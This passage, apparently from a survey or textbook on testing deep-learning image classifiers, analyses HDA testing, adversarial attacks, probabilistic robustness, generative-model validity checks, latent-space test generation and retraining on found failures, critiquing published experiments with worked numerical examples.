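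Selection in proportion to fitness works only with positive numbers, but the loss is negative for every picture that the classifier gets right. The published formula would favour the worst candidates in a population with only negative losses. An implementation therefore has to shift the values to make them positive before selecting.

The algorithm's main novelty is its two fitness functions. While most of the population is correctly classified, fitness is the loss J alone. Once most of the population is misclassified, fitness becomes J + αL, and the search starts to improve appearance as well. If most candidates become correctly classified again, the search returns to J alone.

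In an invented example of the search, the seed is a picture of a 7, the radius r is 0.1, α is 1, and the population has five members. Quality is 1 − MSE/r², so an unaltered picture scores 1 and a picture with every pixel changed by the full 0.1 scores 0.

| Generation | Range of losses | Failing | Average quality | Fitness used next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.60 to −0.40 | 0 of 5 | 0.67 | loss |
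| 50 | −0.15 to 0.05 | 1 of 5 | 0.55 | loss |
| 70 | −0.02 to 0.30 | 4 of 5 | 0.45 | loss + quality |
| 120 | −0.08 to 0.12 | 2 of 5 | 0.75 | loss |
| 130 | 0.01 to 0.15 | 5 of 5 | 0.70 | loss + quality |

Suppose two parents in an early generation change the first four pixels by (+0.08, −0.02, +0.05, −0.09) and (−0.03, +0.07, +0.01, +0.04). Swapping the second and fourth values gives one child with (+0.08, +0.07, +0.05, +0.04) and another with (−0.03, −0.02, +0.01, −0.09). A mutation might then change the first child's +0.05 to −0.01. If brightening these pixels makes the 7 look more like a 1 to the classifier, the first child has a higher loss than either parent and will probably become a parent.

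After generation 70, the search scores each candidate by adding its quality to its loss. Candidate A has a loss of 0.30 and a quality of 0.40, for a total of 0.70. Candidate B has a loss of 0.10 and a quality of 0.70, for a total of 0.80. Candidate C has a loss of −0.05 and a quality of 0.90, so it scores highest at 0.85, even though the classifier labels it correctly. Pictures like C spread until, at generation 120, the classifier labels most of the population correctly. The search then returns to scoring by loss alone, and the number of failures rises again. An ordinary genetic algorithm, with J + αL as its only fitness function, would continue to favour C.

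Huang and colleagues observed this difference when they varied α. As the weight on quality grew, the share of failing pictures in the ordinary algorithm's population fell sharply to zero. In the two-step version's population, the share stayed at about 60%, which is roughly what the switching rule should produce. The two-step version is therefore much less sensitive to the choice of α. Large weights matter because the altered pictures reached a high SSIM only at weights where the ordinary algorithm had difficulty finding failures or found none. As published, though, the two-step version returns the candidates with the highest combined fitness without checking that they fail, so a tester should discard any that do not fail, such as C.

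### What the search gains and costs

The usual alternative is projected gradient descent (PGD). It calculates the gradient of the loss, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, brings any pixel that has left the norm ball back to its edge, and repeats. Huang and colleagues ran PGD for ten steps and started both methods from the seeds that HDA testing had selected.

| Data set | Seeds with a failure, PGD | Seeds with a failure, HDA | FID, PGD | FID, HDA | Seconds, PGD | Seconds, HDA |
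|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 78.5% | 67.6% | 0.696 | 0.042 | 0.03 | 204 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100% | 100% | 1.351 | 0.016 | 0.04 | 62 |
| SVHN | 98.9% | 98.9% | 103.3 | 91.1 | 9.5 | 238 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | 98.6 | 65.8 | 9.7 | 709 |
| CelebA | 100% | 100% | 83.7 | 55.5 | 9.5 | 305 |

On MNIST, HDA's search took more than 6,000 times as long and found failures for fewer seeds, but its pictures were much closer to the originals by FID. On SVHN the improvement was modest, and HDA's failures were on average 0.029 from their seeds, almost the full 0.03 that the norm ball allows. The FIDs for the grey and colour data sets are not comparable, because Huang and colleagues calculated them from an autoencoder's features for the grey pictures and from Inception-v3's for the colour ones.

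The MNIST figures also understate what gradient attacks can do. PGD took ten steps of 2/255 each, so it could move a pixel at most 0.078 from its starting value, although the radius was 0.1. AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, found failures for 78.7% of random MNIST seeds, compared with 42.2% for PGD and 20.8% for HDA's genetic search.

It is also unclear how much of the better image quality comes from the genetic algorithm. PGD tried only to raise the loss, while HDA's search also tried to keep the MSE low. Huang and colleagues chose a genetic algorithm partly because a quality measure may have no usable gradient, but MSE has a very simple one. A tester with access to the network could therefore use gradient steps on the same combined objective, probably with a small fraction of the computation. Without that comparison, the experiment mainly shows that a search produces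 smaller changes when its objective rewards them. The genetic algorithm is easier to justify when the tester can see only the classifier's outputs. For that setting, the experiments compared it with coverage-guided testing, which found failures for only 3% of the selected MNIST seeds.

### An unequal comparison on hardened models

Huang and colleagues also tested networks hardened by adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. On these networks, HDA's lead over the attacks became very large. HDA testing found failures for 96.0% of seeds on SVHN, compared with 50.5% for AutoAttack. On MNIST, the figures were 36.8% and 4.9%. They concluded that adversarial training affects HDA testing less than it affects the attacks.

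But the methods started from different pictures. On SVHN, the attacks' seeds had an average latent density of 0.0034, about the same as random seeds, while HDA's seeds averaged 0.0154. HDA testing therefore started from seeds chosen partly for their vulnerability and the attacks from random ones, so the comparison mixes the effect of the seeds with the effect of the search.

The results on normally trained networks suggest that the seeds explain most of the difference. On MNIST, starting from selected seeds raised the success of HDA's search from 20.8% to 67.6%, and it also helped PGD greatly. When both methods started from the same selected seeds, HDA's search never found failures for more of them than PGD did. A search that is weaker on ordinary networks is unlikely to become far stronger than AutoAttack on hardened ones. Running AutoAttack from HDA's own seeds would settle whether the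 seeds explain the difference.

If the advantage comes from the seeds, a tester can keep HDA's selection method and replace its slow genetic algorithm with a fast attack. The only remaining reason to use the genetic algorithm would be that the failures it finds are less noticeable, so the value of the local stage would depend on whether less noticeable failures are more probable.

### Imperceptible changes and probable ones

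The idea that small changes are probable has some basis. Suppose a camera adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of n pixels. The logarithm of the probability density of an altered picture is then

$$\log p(x'\mid x)=\text{constant}-\frac{n}{2\sigma^2}\,\text{MSE}(x,x').$$

Minimising the MSE is the same as maximising this density, so using MSE as a substitute for the local distribution means assuming that simple sensor noise is the only thing that changes a picture.

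Even under that assumption, a failure close to the seed may be extremely improbable. In the earlier example of a "7" with 784 pixels, shifting every pixel by 0.0195 in the harmful direction flips the label, with an MSE of 0.00038. Sensor noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 has a larger MSE, typically 0.0004, but it practically never flips the label, because the noise would have to reach about 27 standard deviations in the harmful direction. The failing picture therefore has better perceptual quality than a typical noisy one, although users will almost never see it.

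As with latent density, a high density at one point does not mean a high probability. What matters to users is the total probability of the failing pictures. If η is the norm ball and I(x′) is 1 where the classifier is correct and 0 elsewhere, the local robustness is

$$R(\eta,y)=\int_{\eta} I(x')\,p(x'\mid x'\in\eta)\,dx',$$

and the local failure probability is 1 − R. Finding one failure shows only that the ball contains a failing picture, and around most of the selected MNIST seeds the failing share was negligible.

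Researchers now usually call this quantity probabilistic robustness. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes it as a compromise between average accuracy and worst-case robustness, because it requires a correct output for most perturbations instead of all of them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *PRBench*, a benchmark of 229 trained models, that it can differ greatly from worst-case robustness. A normally trained CIFAR-10 network misclassified every test picture under AutoAttack. But when the researchers added uniform random noise with the same radius of 0.03 to pictures that the network had classified correctly, the label stayed correct 97.6% of the time.

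The failures were also unevenly spread. For about 90% of the pictures, at least 99% of the random perturbations left the output correct. These pictures account for at most 0.9 percentage points of the 2.4% failure rate, so more than 60% of the failures came from the other tenth. Random sampling can identify this vulnerable tenth, but a search that finds an adversarial example near every picture cannot distinguish it from the rest.

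The same experiment casts doubt on the preference for imperceptible changes. When Zhang and colleagues increased the radius of the random noise to 0.12, which makes it much easier to see, the label stayed correct only 47% of the time. If a cheap camera often produces such noise in poor light, the resulting failures matter far more than any that HDA's search could find within a radius of 0.03.

Plain sampling needs a very large number of samples when failures are very rare. For such cases, *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) lists methods based on adaptive multi-level splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. A tester might draw 1,000 perturbations, keep the 10% with the highest loss, and then draw new ones at random from all perturbations with at least the lowest loss kept. If it takes nine such rounds to reach the failures, their probability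 is about 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. This resembles a genetic algorithm, but each round samples from the assumed local distribution, so the method estimates the probability of failure as well as finding failures.

### Blur, brightness and other visible changes

The search leaves out some changes that are common and harmless to the human eye, because everyday disturbances may not resemble pixel noise. If a lamp makes every pixel brighter by 0.2, the change is easy to see, the PSNR is only 14 decibels, and the picture lies far outside all the norm balls that Huang and colleagues used. SSIM penalizes brightening less, because the pattern of light and dark stays the same, but the norm ball still excludes the picture. Moving a camera by one pixel can also change many pixel values greatly at the edges of objects, even though a person would hardly notice.

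Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, measured the effects of more natural changes. They simulated six kinds of disturbance on PathMNIST, a set of microscope images of bowel tissue in nine classes. One of their networks, ResNet-18, classified 90.7% of the unaltered test images correctly. Its probabilistic robustness was 77% under changes of colour saturation, 66% under defocus and 40% under motion blur. A larger network, ResNet-50, was more accurate on the unaltered images, but its probabilistic robustness under motion blur was still only 41%.

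These figures measure how the network behaves when a disturbance occurs, but not how often the disturbance occurs. A profile-guided tester needs both, and can weight the failure rate under each disturbance by the share of use in which it occurs, as with the classes of bottles.

Suppose that, at the recycling plant, 5% of pictures have motion blur and the classifier fails on 40% of them. The other 95% have only faint sensor noise, which causes failures in 0.01% of them. Blur then contributes 0.02 to the failure probability, about 200 times as much as the 0.000095 from noise. A tester who searched only for failures caused by imperceptible changes would use the whole local budget on the smaller contribution.

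Most research on probabilistic robustness has the same gap. Of the 15 entries in Zhao's 2025 table of evaluation methods, 12 use noise inside a norm ball, two use changes such as rotation, and one alters the characters of a text prompt. This is partly for convenience, because researchers can sample uniform noise without data from the application but need such data to estimate a distribution of blur.

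### When the local distribution is unknown

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* that testers rarely know how perturbations are distributed in practice, and that noise can depend on the picture. For instance, dark areas may be noisier and fast objects more blurred. The paper defines robustness as the lowest value over a set of admissible distributions instead of assuming one distribution.

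To estimate it, they train a small network to produce a mixture of Gaussian distributions whose perturbations cause as many failures as possible while staying inside the norm ball. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 16/255, the label stayed correct 97.2% of the time under uniform noise, 76.3% under the learned distribution, and 0% under AutoAttack.

The middle figure is a useful warning that uniform noise may be too optimistic, but it does not estimate what happens in use, because the learned distribution comes from the images and the classifier rather than from recordings of real disturbances. The figure also depends on which distributions are allowed. Wang and colleagues prove that if the allowed set includes a distribution that always produces the same failing perturbation, the measure becomes worst-case robustness again.

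The estimate may be higher than the true minimum, so a tester cannot treat it as a guaranteed lower bound. Letting the noise depend on the picture can only lower the true minimum, because the search has more distributions to choose from. But in one comparison, the estimate was 84.2% when the noise depended on the picture and 73.3% when it did not, so the training must have missed worse distributions in the first case.

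Where testers can collect some data, a better local distribution would describe physical conditions instead of individual pixels. They could record how often the conveyor belt causes blur, how long the blur is, and how the brightness varies during the day. Let T be a program that applies conditions θ, such as a blur of four pixels and a 20% loss of light, to the seed. The search then becomes

$$\max_\theta\; J\bigl(f(T_\theta(x)),y\bigr)+\alpha\log p(\theta\mid x),$$

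where p is estimated from the records. HDA's two-step algorithm could solve this problem with few changes, by crossing and mutating conditions instead of pixels. It would also keep its advantage of needing no gradients, which many image-processing programs don't provide.

With only two or three conditions to vary, the tester may not need a search, because drawing conditions at random from p estimates the failing share directly. If the tester used HDA's maximum of about 500,000 classifications on random draws for one seed and saw no failures, the failing share would be below about 1 in 170,000 with 95% confidence. A few thousand draws would be enough to find the failures that users are likely to meet, and the tester could use the remaining classifications on other seeds.

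However, the norm ball no longer helps ensure that the true label still applies to the altered picture. Heavy blur can make a glass bottle indistinguishable from a plastic one, so a "failure" on such a picture may not be a mistake by the model. Testers can limit each disturbance to strengths at which people still recognise the object, but they have to find those limits by showing altered pictures to people.

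## Generating new inputs with generative models

A search inside a norm ball cannot turn an upright bottle into a tilted one or rewrite a digit in another person's handwriting, although users will submit many such pictures. Larger changes can produce these inputs, but testers then need another way to keep them recognisable and correctly labelled. They can keep changing pixels and use a generative model to score how closely each result resembles a valid input, or they can change an image's coordinates in latent space and decode them into a new picture.

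### Scoring tests for validity

*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) defines a valid input as one that a human expert can confidently give a label from the task's domain. A digitally altered photograph of a dog may look unrealistic and still be valid, because people can see that it is a dog. Conventional programs often reject invalid inputs with an error message, but a digit classifier given a picture of a shoe still outputs a digit.

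*Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021) estimates validity with a variational autoencoder trained on the classifier's training data. The decoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each pixel. The reconstruction probability is the probability density these distributions assign to the original image, and it is high when the autoencoder reconstructs the image closely.

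In an invented example, the decoder gives each background pixel of a handwritten digit a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05. A background pixel with a brightness of 0.1 is two standard deviations from the mean, which lowers the log density by 2. If 500 background pixels have this brightness, the log density falls by 1,000. A person would see a digit on slightly grey paper, but the image's score would be extremely low.

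To set a threshold for the score, Dola and colleagues computed the score for MNIST's test digits and for pictures of clothing, then chose the threshold with the highest F-measure (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), which was 0.99. For SVHN's house numbers, with CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles as the foreign images, the highest F-measure was 0.94. They didn't test CIFAR-10 classifiers because of the likelihood paradox. Telling digits from shirts is much easier than telling a damaged digit from an unreadable one, so a high F-measure here is weak evidence that the threshold works on generated tests.

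Dola and colleagues applied the threshold to tests from three earlier generators. DeepXplore changes pictures until several networks disagree about them, DLFuzz adds small perturbations to mislead a single network, and DeepConcolic adapts a technique that combines running a program with symbolic reasoning about its paths. On average, 42% of the tests were invalid. The share ranged from 100% for DeepConcolic to less than 1% for the tests DeepXplore made for MNIST by altering small squares. When DeepXplore instead covered part of a digit with a patch, more than 90% of its tests were invalid.

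Whether a test counted as invalid also depended on the generative model. When Dola and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with PixelCNN++, a model that computes an explicit density for each image, the share of invalid DLFuzz tests for one MNIST network rose from less than 1% to 100%. The average of 42% therefore reflects the choice of an autoencoder as well as the quality of the tests.

### Steering the search with the score

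A tester could generate tests as before and discard the invalid ones. Berend (2021), in *Distribution Awareness for AI System Testing*, reports that a distribution-aware technique filtered out up to 55% of the failing tests on CIFAR-10. Filtering wastes the effort that went into the discarded tests, however, so Dola and colleagues also built the score into the search:

1. Pass the current picture through the encoder and decoder, and compute its reconstruction probability.
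2. Add this probability, multiplied by a weight λ, to the original generator's objective:

$$\text{obj}(x)=\text{obj}_1(x)+\lambda\,p(x\mid\mu_{\hat x},\sigma_{\hat x}).$$

3. Compute the gradient of the sum with respect to the pixels, and move the picture a step in the direction that raises it.
4. Keep the picture if it causes a failure and its reconstruction probability reaches the threshold. Otherwise, return to step 1 until the iterations run out.

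When DeepXplore is the original generator, obj₁ rewards disagreement between networks and the activation of new neurons. From 200 seeds, DeepXplore alone found one valid failing test for LeNet-1, a small digit classifier, and the combined search found 29. The combined search found more than five times as many valid tests as DeepXplore alone over four MNIST networks, and about 1.6 times as many on SVHN.

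The evidence for these gains is circular, because the same autoencoder guided the search and decided which results were valid. A search that maximises a score can find pictures on which the score is wrong, just as it finds pictures the classifier gets wrong. Scoring the final tests with a different generative model, or having people check a sample, would show how much of the improvement is real.

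### Invalid tests and neuron coverage

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test. The measure is modeled on code coverage, the share of a program's code that a set of tests runs. In conventional software, invalid inputs mostly exercise the code that checks inputs, so they rarely inflate coverage of the rest. A neural network has no separate part for checking inputs, and invalid images activate many of the same neurons as valid ones.

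Dola and colleagues found that 100 valid DeepXplore tests covered 36 of LeNet-1's 52 neurons, a coverage of 0.692. Adding 100 invalid tests raised this to 42 neurons, or 0.808. Part of the rise may come from doubling the number of tests, since another 100 valid tests might also have activated some of the six extra neurons. But a tester who looked only at coverage would have counted the invalid tests as an improvement.

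Across eight networks, three generators and four coverage measures, invalid tests achieved at least as much coverage as valid ones in 72% of comparisons. This figure somewhat overstates the problem, because a third of the comparisons involve DeepConcolic, which produced no valid tests. Even so, aiming for high coverage does little to steer a generator away from invalid pictures.

It is also unclear how closely coverage is related to the failures that matter. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 89 papers and still lists the correlation between structural coverage and the aims of testing as an open challenge. *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) compared seven coverage measures on four image data sets. The fastest took about two hours on average and the slowest more than two days, but the resulting tests differed only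 modestly in how much robustness developers could gain from them.

Vekariya and colleagues' method changes brightness, adds fog or rain, and blurs images without strictly limiting the size of the change, so it includes disturbances that a small norm ball excludes. However, they describe their targets, called corner cases, as rare inputs from low-probability regions of the input space, whereas a profile-guided tester looks for frequent inputs.

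### Searching in latent space

A generator that works in latent space changes features such as the slant or thickness of a digit, because the decoder turns most points near the encoded images into something that resembles the training data. Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020), in *SINVAD*, used a simple search of this kind:

1. Train a variational autoencoder on the images. For MNIST, Kang and colleagues used 400 latent numbers.
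2. Start from a random latent point. To test around a seed, encode the seed instead.
3. Add a random number from a standard Gaussian to one coordinate, and decode the result into a picture.
4. Run the classifier on the picture, and keep the change only if the fitness has improved.
5. Move on to the next coordinate and repeat.

The fitness depends on what the tester is looking for. In their first experiment, Kang and colleagues searched the latent space for pictures with a chosen level of surprise, measured by the density of their neuron activations. For comparison, they ran the same search directly on pixels. Both searches reached similar fitness, but the pixel search produced something like static, while the latent search produced a picture resembling a digit. To look for failures, a tester can use the classifier's probability for a wrong class as the fitness.

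A typical step is about as large as a coordinate's typical spread over the whole data set, so a few accepted steps can replace the seed's features with those of a quite different picture.

Byun, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2020), in *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers*, tried to control the label by giving it to the encoder and decoder as an extra input. They also trained a second autoencoder on the latent points of the first, so that random draws would fall closer to where real images lie. Their method works as follows:

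1. Choose a label at random.
2. Choose a point in the second autoencoder's latent space.
3. Decode the point with the chosen label, first into the latent space of the first autoencoder and then into a picture.
4. Run the classifier on the picture. If its output differs from the chosen label, treat the picture as a failure.
5. Discard the failure if its latent point is too close to an earlier one with the same label.
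6. Repeat until there are enough tests.

In step 1, every class is equally likely. A tester who knows the operational profile could instead choose labels in proportion to how often each class occurs in use. If the tester also drew the latent points at random, the share of failures before step 5 would estimate the failure probability, provided that the generated pictures were distributed like real ones and had the intended labels.

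Byun and colleagues also offer a guided way to choose the point u in step 2, by maximising a weighted sum of two terms. One is high when the classifier is uncertain, which they measure by switching off random neurons and observing how much the output varies. The other, which they call sample plausibility, keeps the search near the centre of the latent space:

$$o_2(u)=\sum_i e^{-u_i^2}.$$

They added it because a standard Gaussian in two dimensions has a density about 3,000 times lower at (3, 3) than at (1, 1), and pictures decoded from points that far out may look unrealistic. But it is a weak safeguard because it adds up the terms for each coordinate. In eight dimensions, moving one coordinate from 0 to 5 lowers the sum only from 8 to 7, although the Gaussian density falls by a factor of about 270,000. Multiplying the terms would penalise a single extreme coordinate much more strongly.

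Neither term measures how often an input occurs in use. The uncertainty term also draws the search towards places where classes overlap. Byun and colleagues show a latent space in which 4s and 9s overlap, and note that a picture decoded from the overlap may look somewhat like both.

### GANs, anchors and diffusion models

Some newer methods use better image generators or move through latent space more deliberately. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) studied truncation in generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to produce pictures that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. Truncation restricts latent points to a more typical range, which usually makes pictures more convincing but less varied. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, they compared random truncation with a method that mixes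 two latent codes and uses a binary search. The mixing method revealed more faults and produced more valid and more diverse tests.

A binary search works well here because mixing two latent codes reduces the problem to one number. If the classifier outputs "7" for one code and "1" for the other, the tester can try the point halfway between them, keep the half in which the output changes, and repeat. Ten steps locate the change to within about a thousandth of the distance between the codes.

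*Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a similar method called LATTE. It pairs each seed with anchors from other classes and produces one new latent point per pair, so it avoids the repeated refinement of a genetic search. The paper treats a change in the classifier's output as a possible error worth examining, since the image may be ambiguous.

Diffusion models generate pictures by starting from random noise and removing it over many steps. Testers can search over the starting noise much as they search over latent points. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models for Infrared Data Generation* (2025) describes such a search, though for improving infrared images rather than finding failures. The simplest version draws several noise samples, turns each into a picture, scores the pictures with a separate model called a verifier, and returns the best.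 A tester could add the classifier's loss to the verifier's score to look for convincing pictures that the classifier gets wrong.

The infrared paper warns of verifier hacking, in which the search exploits the verifier's biases and finds pictures with high scores but no better quality. Dola and colleagues' combined objective carries the same risk. To reduce it, the infrared paper also considers a search that moves through the noise space in small steps instead of picking the best of many unrelated samples.

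Diffusion also takes more computation. An autoencoder's decoder generates an image in one pass, whereas a diffusion model with 50 denoising steps needs 50. HDA's genetic search may examine roughly 500,000 candidates for one seed, which would take 25 million passes with this diffusion model. The extra computation may be worthwhile for photographs, which a small autoencoder often blurs. A blurred image can cause a failure that a camera image would never cause. Testers can check for this by decoding the unaltered seed. If the classifier misclassifies the decoded seed, the decoder may be responsible.

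### When a 7 becomes a 1

Even a sharp, convincing picture may have the wrong label. Suppose a tester moves in a straight line from the latent point of a 7 to that of a 1. The classifier's output changes from 7 to 1 at 40% of the way along. People see a 7 until 45%, disagree between 45% and 60%, and then see a 1. Only the pictures between 40% and 45% are clear failures. A generator that reports every picture after 40% as a misclassified 7 would mostly report ambiguous pictures and correctly classified 1s.

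A binary search, which stops just after the output changes, would catch the clear failures in this example. But if the classifier changed its output at 50%, where people also disagree, the search would find only an ambiguous picture.

Good classifiers make the problem worse. Let c be the share of generated pictures whose true label has changed, and let e be the classifier's error rate on the others. If the classifier almost never gives a changed picture its old label, the share of reported failures that are false is about

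$$\frac{c}{c+(1-c)\,e}.$$

With c = 0.02 and e = 0.01, 67% of the reported failures are false. With the same generator and a better classifier, whose error rate is 0.001, 95% are false. Riccio and Tonella mention a related result from their earlier work, in which generated failures were more likely to be invalid for good networks than for poor ones.

Label errors also distort estimates of reliability. In the same example, testing would count about 3% of the generated pictures as failures when the true error rate is 1%. If the classifier then improved tenfold, to a true error rate of 0.1%, the measured rate would fall only to about 2.1%.

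Giving the decoder a label, as Byun and colleagues do, should lower c but cannot reduce it to zero. The decoder has learned what a 7 usually looks like, but it may still produce an image that people read as a 1 when it decodes an unusual point, and a search for failures will favour such points.

### Human judgements of generated tests

Riccio and Tonella measured how often this happens by testing five generators on two digit tasks, MNIST and SVHN, and on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Besides DeepXplore, DLFuzz and SINVAD, they tested Feature Perturbations, which alters the output of a GAN's early layers, and DeepJanus, which redraws a digit as an outline and moves the outline's control points. Each generator made 100 supposed failures for each digit task, all starting from the label "5", and 20 for ImageNet, all starting from the label "pizza".

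Riccio and Tonella recruited 220 people through a crowdsourcing site. Two people looked at each picture and either assigned it a class or rejected it as outside the task. The researchers left out pictures on which the two disagreed. In the table, "valid" is the share of the remaining pictures that people accepted, and "label kept" is the share of valid pictures to which people assigned the original label.

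| Generator | MNIST: valid | MNIST: label kept | SVHN: valid | SVHN: label kept | ImageNet: valid | ImageNet: label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% | 90% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% | 100% | 95% |
| SINVAD | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% | 60% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% | not tested | not tested |

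Checking the label as well as validity greatly reduces the number of failures that SINVAD can be said to have found on SVHN. Of its 100 supposed failures, people agreed about the validity of 74 and accepted 67 as house numbers, but only about six of these still showed the original digit, 5. Nearly all of the others showed a different digit, and the classifier may have read many of them correctly.

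The pixel-based generators mostly kept labels better than the generative models did, but half of DLFuzz's valid SVHN pictures lost their original label, perhaps because the original pictures are small and blurred, and some contain parts of neighbouring digits. Feature Perturbations kept every label on ImageNet, so generative models can preserve labels too. Riccio and Tonella suspect that Feature Perturbations did better than SINVAD partly because it keeps the generator's internal values within their range during training.

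The study was limited to one starting label per task, only 20 ImageNet pictures per generator, and two people per picture. It also excluded pictures on which the two people disagreed, about a quarter of those for SVHN, and so lost many of the most ambiguous cases. But these limits cannot alone account for a figure as low as 9%.

### How well automated checks match people

Riccio and Tonella also ran two automated checks, the one by Dola and colleagues and SelfOracle. SelfOracle rejects pictures that its autoencoder rebuilds poorly, and it needs no foreign images to set its threshold. Together the checks accepted 84% of the pictures. Their results matched people's judgments 78% of the time, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match.

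That figure is less impressive than it seems, because people accepted most of the pictures. Accepting every picture would have matched people's judgments about 88% of the time, averaged in the same way. Both automated checks accepted all 19 MNIST pictures that people rejected. Dola and colleagues' check also rejected 138 MNIST pictures that people accepted, including 59 of the 99 DLFuzz pictures on which people agreed.

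This is probably because the checks measure similarity to the training data. MNIST digits have a completely black background, so faint background noise can greatly lower an image's score even when people can still read the digit easily. On ImageNet the checks were too lenient instead. They accepted all of SINVAD's pictures, although people rejected 40% of the pictures on which they agreed with one another. An autoencoder that has learned to rebuild the textures of many different photographs can apparently also rebuild a meaningless mixture of those textures.

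Neither check is designed to detect a changed label. A perfectly drawn 1 belongs to the distribution of digits, so it passes even if its expected label is 7. Testers still need people, or at least an independent classifier, to confirm labels. An independent classifier is cheaper, but it may make the same mistakes as the one under test.

Riccio and Tonella suggest combining the approaches by using a generative model to create novel pictures, checking their validity, and then using them as seeds for imperceptible pixel changes. This would suit HDA testing well. A person would label each new seed once, and all the tests around that seed would probably keep its label because the norm ball is small.

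### HDA against the filter and latent search

Huang and colleagues compared HDA testing with latent search and with the combined search of Dola and colleagues, which the table calls the filter method. They counted a failure as valid if it passed Dola and colleagues' threshold.

| Method | MNIST: valid failures | MNIST: average perturbation | SVHN: valid failures | SVHN: average perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
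| Filter | 22.5% | 0.917 | 11.3% | 0.811 |
| Latent search | 98.5% | 0.558 | 100% | 0.252 |
| HDA | 99.3% | 0.076 | 100% | 0.029 |

The filter method's low validity is surprising because Dola and colleagues' published algorithm keeps only tests that pass the threshold. Huang and colleagues presumably counted failures before this final check. With the check, the method would find fewer failures, but all would be valid by this measure.

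The other two methods, latent search and HDA, differ little in validity score. Latent search generates images with an autoencoder's decoder, so another autoencoder can usually reconstruct them well. HDA's images are nearly identical to real ones. Both methods were therefore likely to score high, and the score doesn't measure whether an image's original label is still correct.

The perturbations differ much more, but the design of the comparison favours HDA. Huang and colleagues limited perturbations to the norm ball's radius, 0.1 on MNIST and 0.03 on SVHN, only for HDA. This kept HDA's averages within these limits, while the other methods could exceed them.

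Exceeding the radius doesn't prove that a label has changed, either. Shifting a white digit on a black background by one pixel gives a perturbation of about 1, ten times the radius, but people would still read the same digit.

Still, the underlying worry is justified, because the latent-search examples that Huang and colleagues show include a picture whose digit is hard to identify and a supposed 7 that looks like a 1. They call this the oracle problem, since the tester no longer knows the correct output. Riccio and Tonella's human judgements are stronger evidence of this problem than the perturbation sizes, because they directly measure whether inputs keep their labels.

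The latent search in this comparison was also simple, as Huang and colleagues sampled points at random from HDA's own latent space without guiding the search. A stronger generator might have produced clearer images. A fairer experiment would give each method the same seeds and the same number of human label checks, then count the genuine failures, weighted by how often such inputs occur in use.

### Valid inputs that the training data lack

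All these methods favour tests that resemble the training data. *DistXplore* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) argues that the training data often differ from what the system meets in use, so tests that follow the training distribution miss valid inputs outside it. DeepJanus's SVHN pictures are an example. They were black-and-white digits, unlike anything in the training set, and the automated checks rejected practically all of them, but people recognised 61% as house numbers.

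A filter could therefore remove the tests that matter most after a change in use. Suppose the recycling plant's developers fit an autoencoder to summer pictures and reject the least typical 1%. Frosted bottles make up only 0.5% of summer pictures, so the filter may reject all of them, and the loss would seem minor. In winter, frosted bottles make up 23% of inputs, and the filtered tests would miss more than three quarters of the failures that users experience.

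DistXplore generates sets of tests that represent different distributions instead of improving each test separately. To find errors that are hard to detect, it makes the tests for one class statistically similar to data from another class. To support retraining, it makes sets of tests that differ from one another. In experiments with eight models and four data sets, it found on average more than twice as many errors as nine existing methods.

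These results don't measure how often users would encounter the errors, so they cannot show that DistXplore improves delivered reliability more than a profile-guided method would. Making inputs from one class resemble another may also increase the risk of changing their correct labels.

Profile-guided testers can reply that an operational profile describes future use, not the training data. If the plant runs all year and winter lasts three months, frosted bottles make up about 6% of its inputs, and a correct profile includes them at that rate. The testers would then collect or simulate pictures of them and fit the validity model to those pictures as well. On this view, DistXplore's objection applies to profiles copied from the training set.

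This reply is sound in principle, but HDA testing as published fits its density to the training images, so the objection applies to it. The reply also covers only changes that someone can foresee. If nobody expects frost, no profile will include it, and a method that deliberately explores different distributions is more likely to find the failures it causes.

A tester could therefore reserve part of the budget for valid inputs outside the current profile, and keep any failures found there even if their present weight is close to zero. If monitoring later shows that frosted bottles have become common, the developers will already have labelled examples of the failure and can repair it without a new search.

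## Repairing the model and measuring whether reliability improved

Users benefit from the discovery of a failure only after a developer repairs the model. Huang and colleagues tested whether retraining a network on its failures works better when HDA testing finds those failures. Their repaired networks classified many more adversarial examples correctly but made more mistakes on ordinary pictures. Whether the repairs improved reliability therefore depends on how often users would encounter such examples.

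### Retraining on the failures found

A developer first gives each failing picture its correct label, which for a small perturbation is the label of its seed, then adds these pictures to the training data and trains the network for a few more epochs (passes through the data). Each training step changes the weights slightly to reduce the loss on the pictures just processed. Because the network uses the same weights for every input, a step that corrects one picture of a 7 also changes the scores of other pictures and can make correct outputs wrong.

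Keeping the original training data helps to limit this damage. Hu and colleagues retrained 71,280 models on three image and two text data sets, using six methods of selecting new data. Retraining on the original and selected data together worked better than retraining on the selected data alone. No selection method was best in every case, and when more than 70% of the new data came from outside the training distribution, random selection did best. A method that is good at finding failures may therefore not select the best data for repairing the model.

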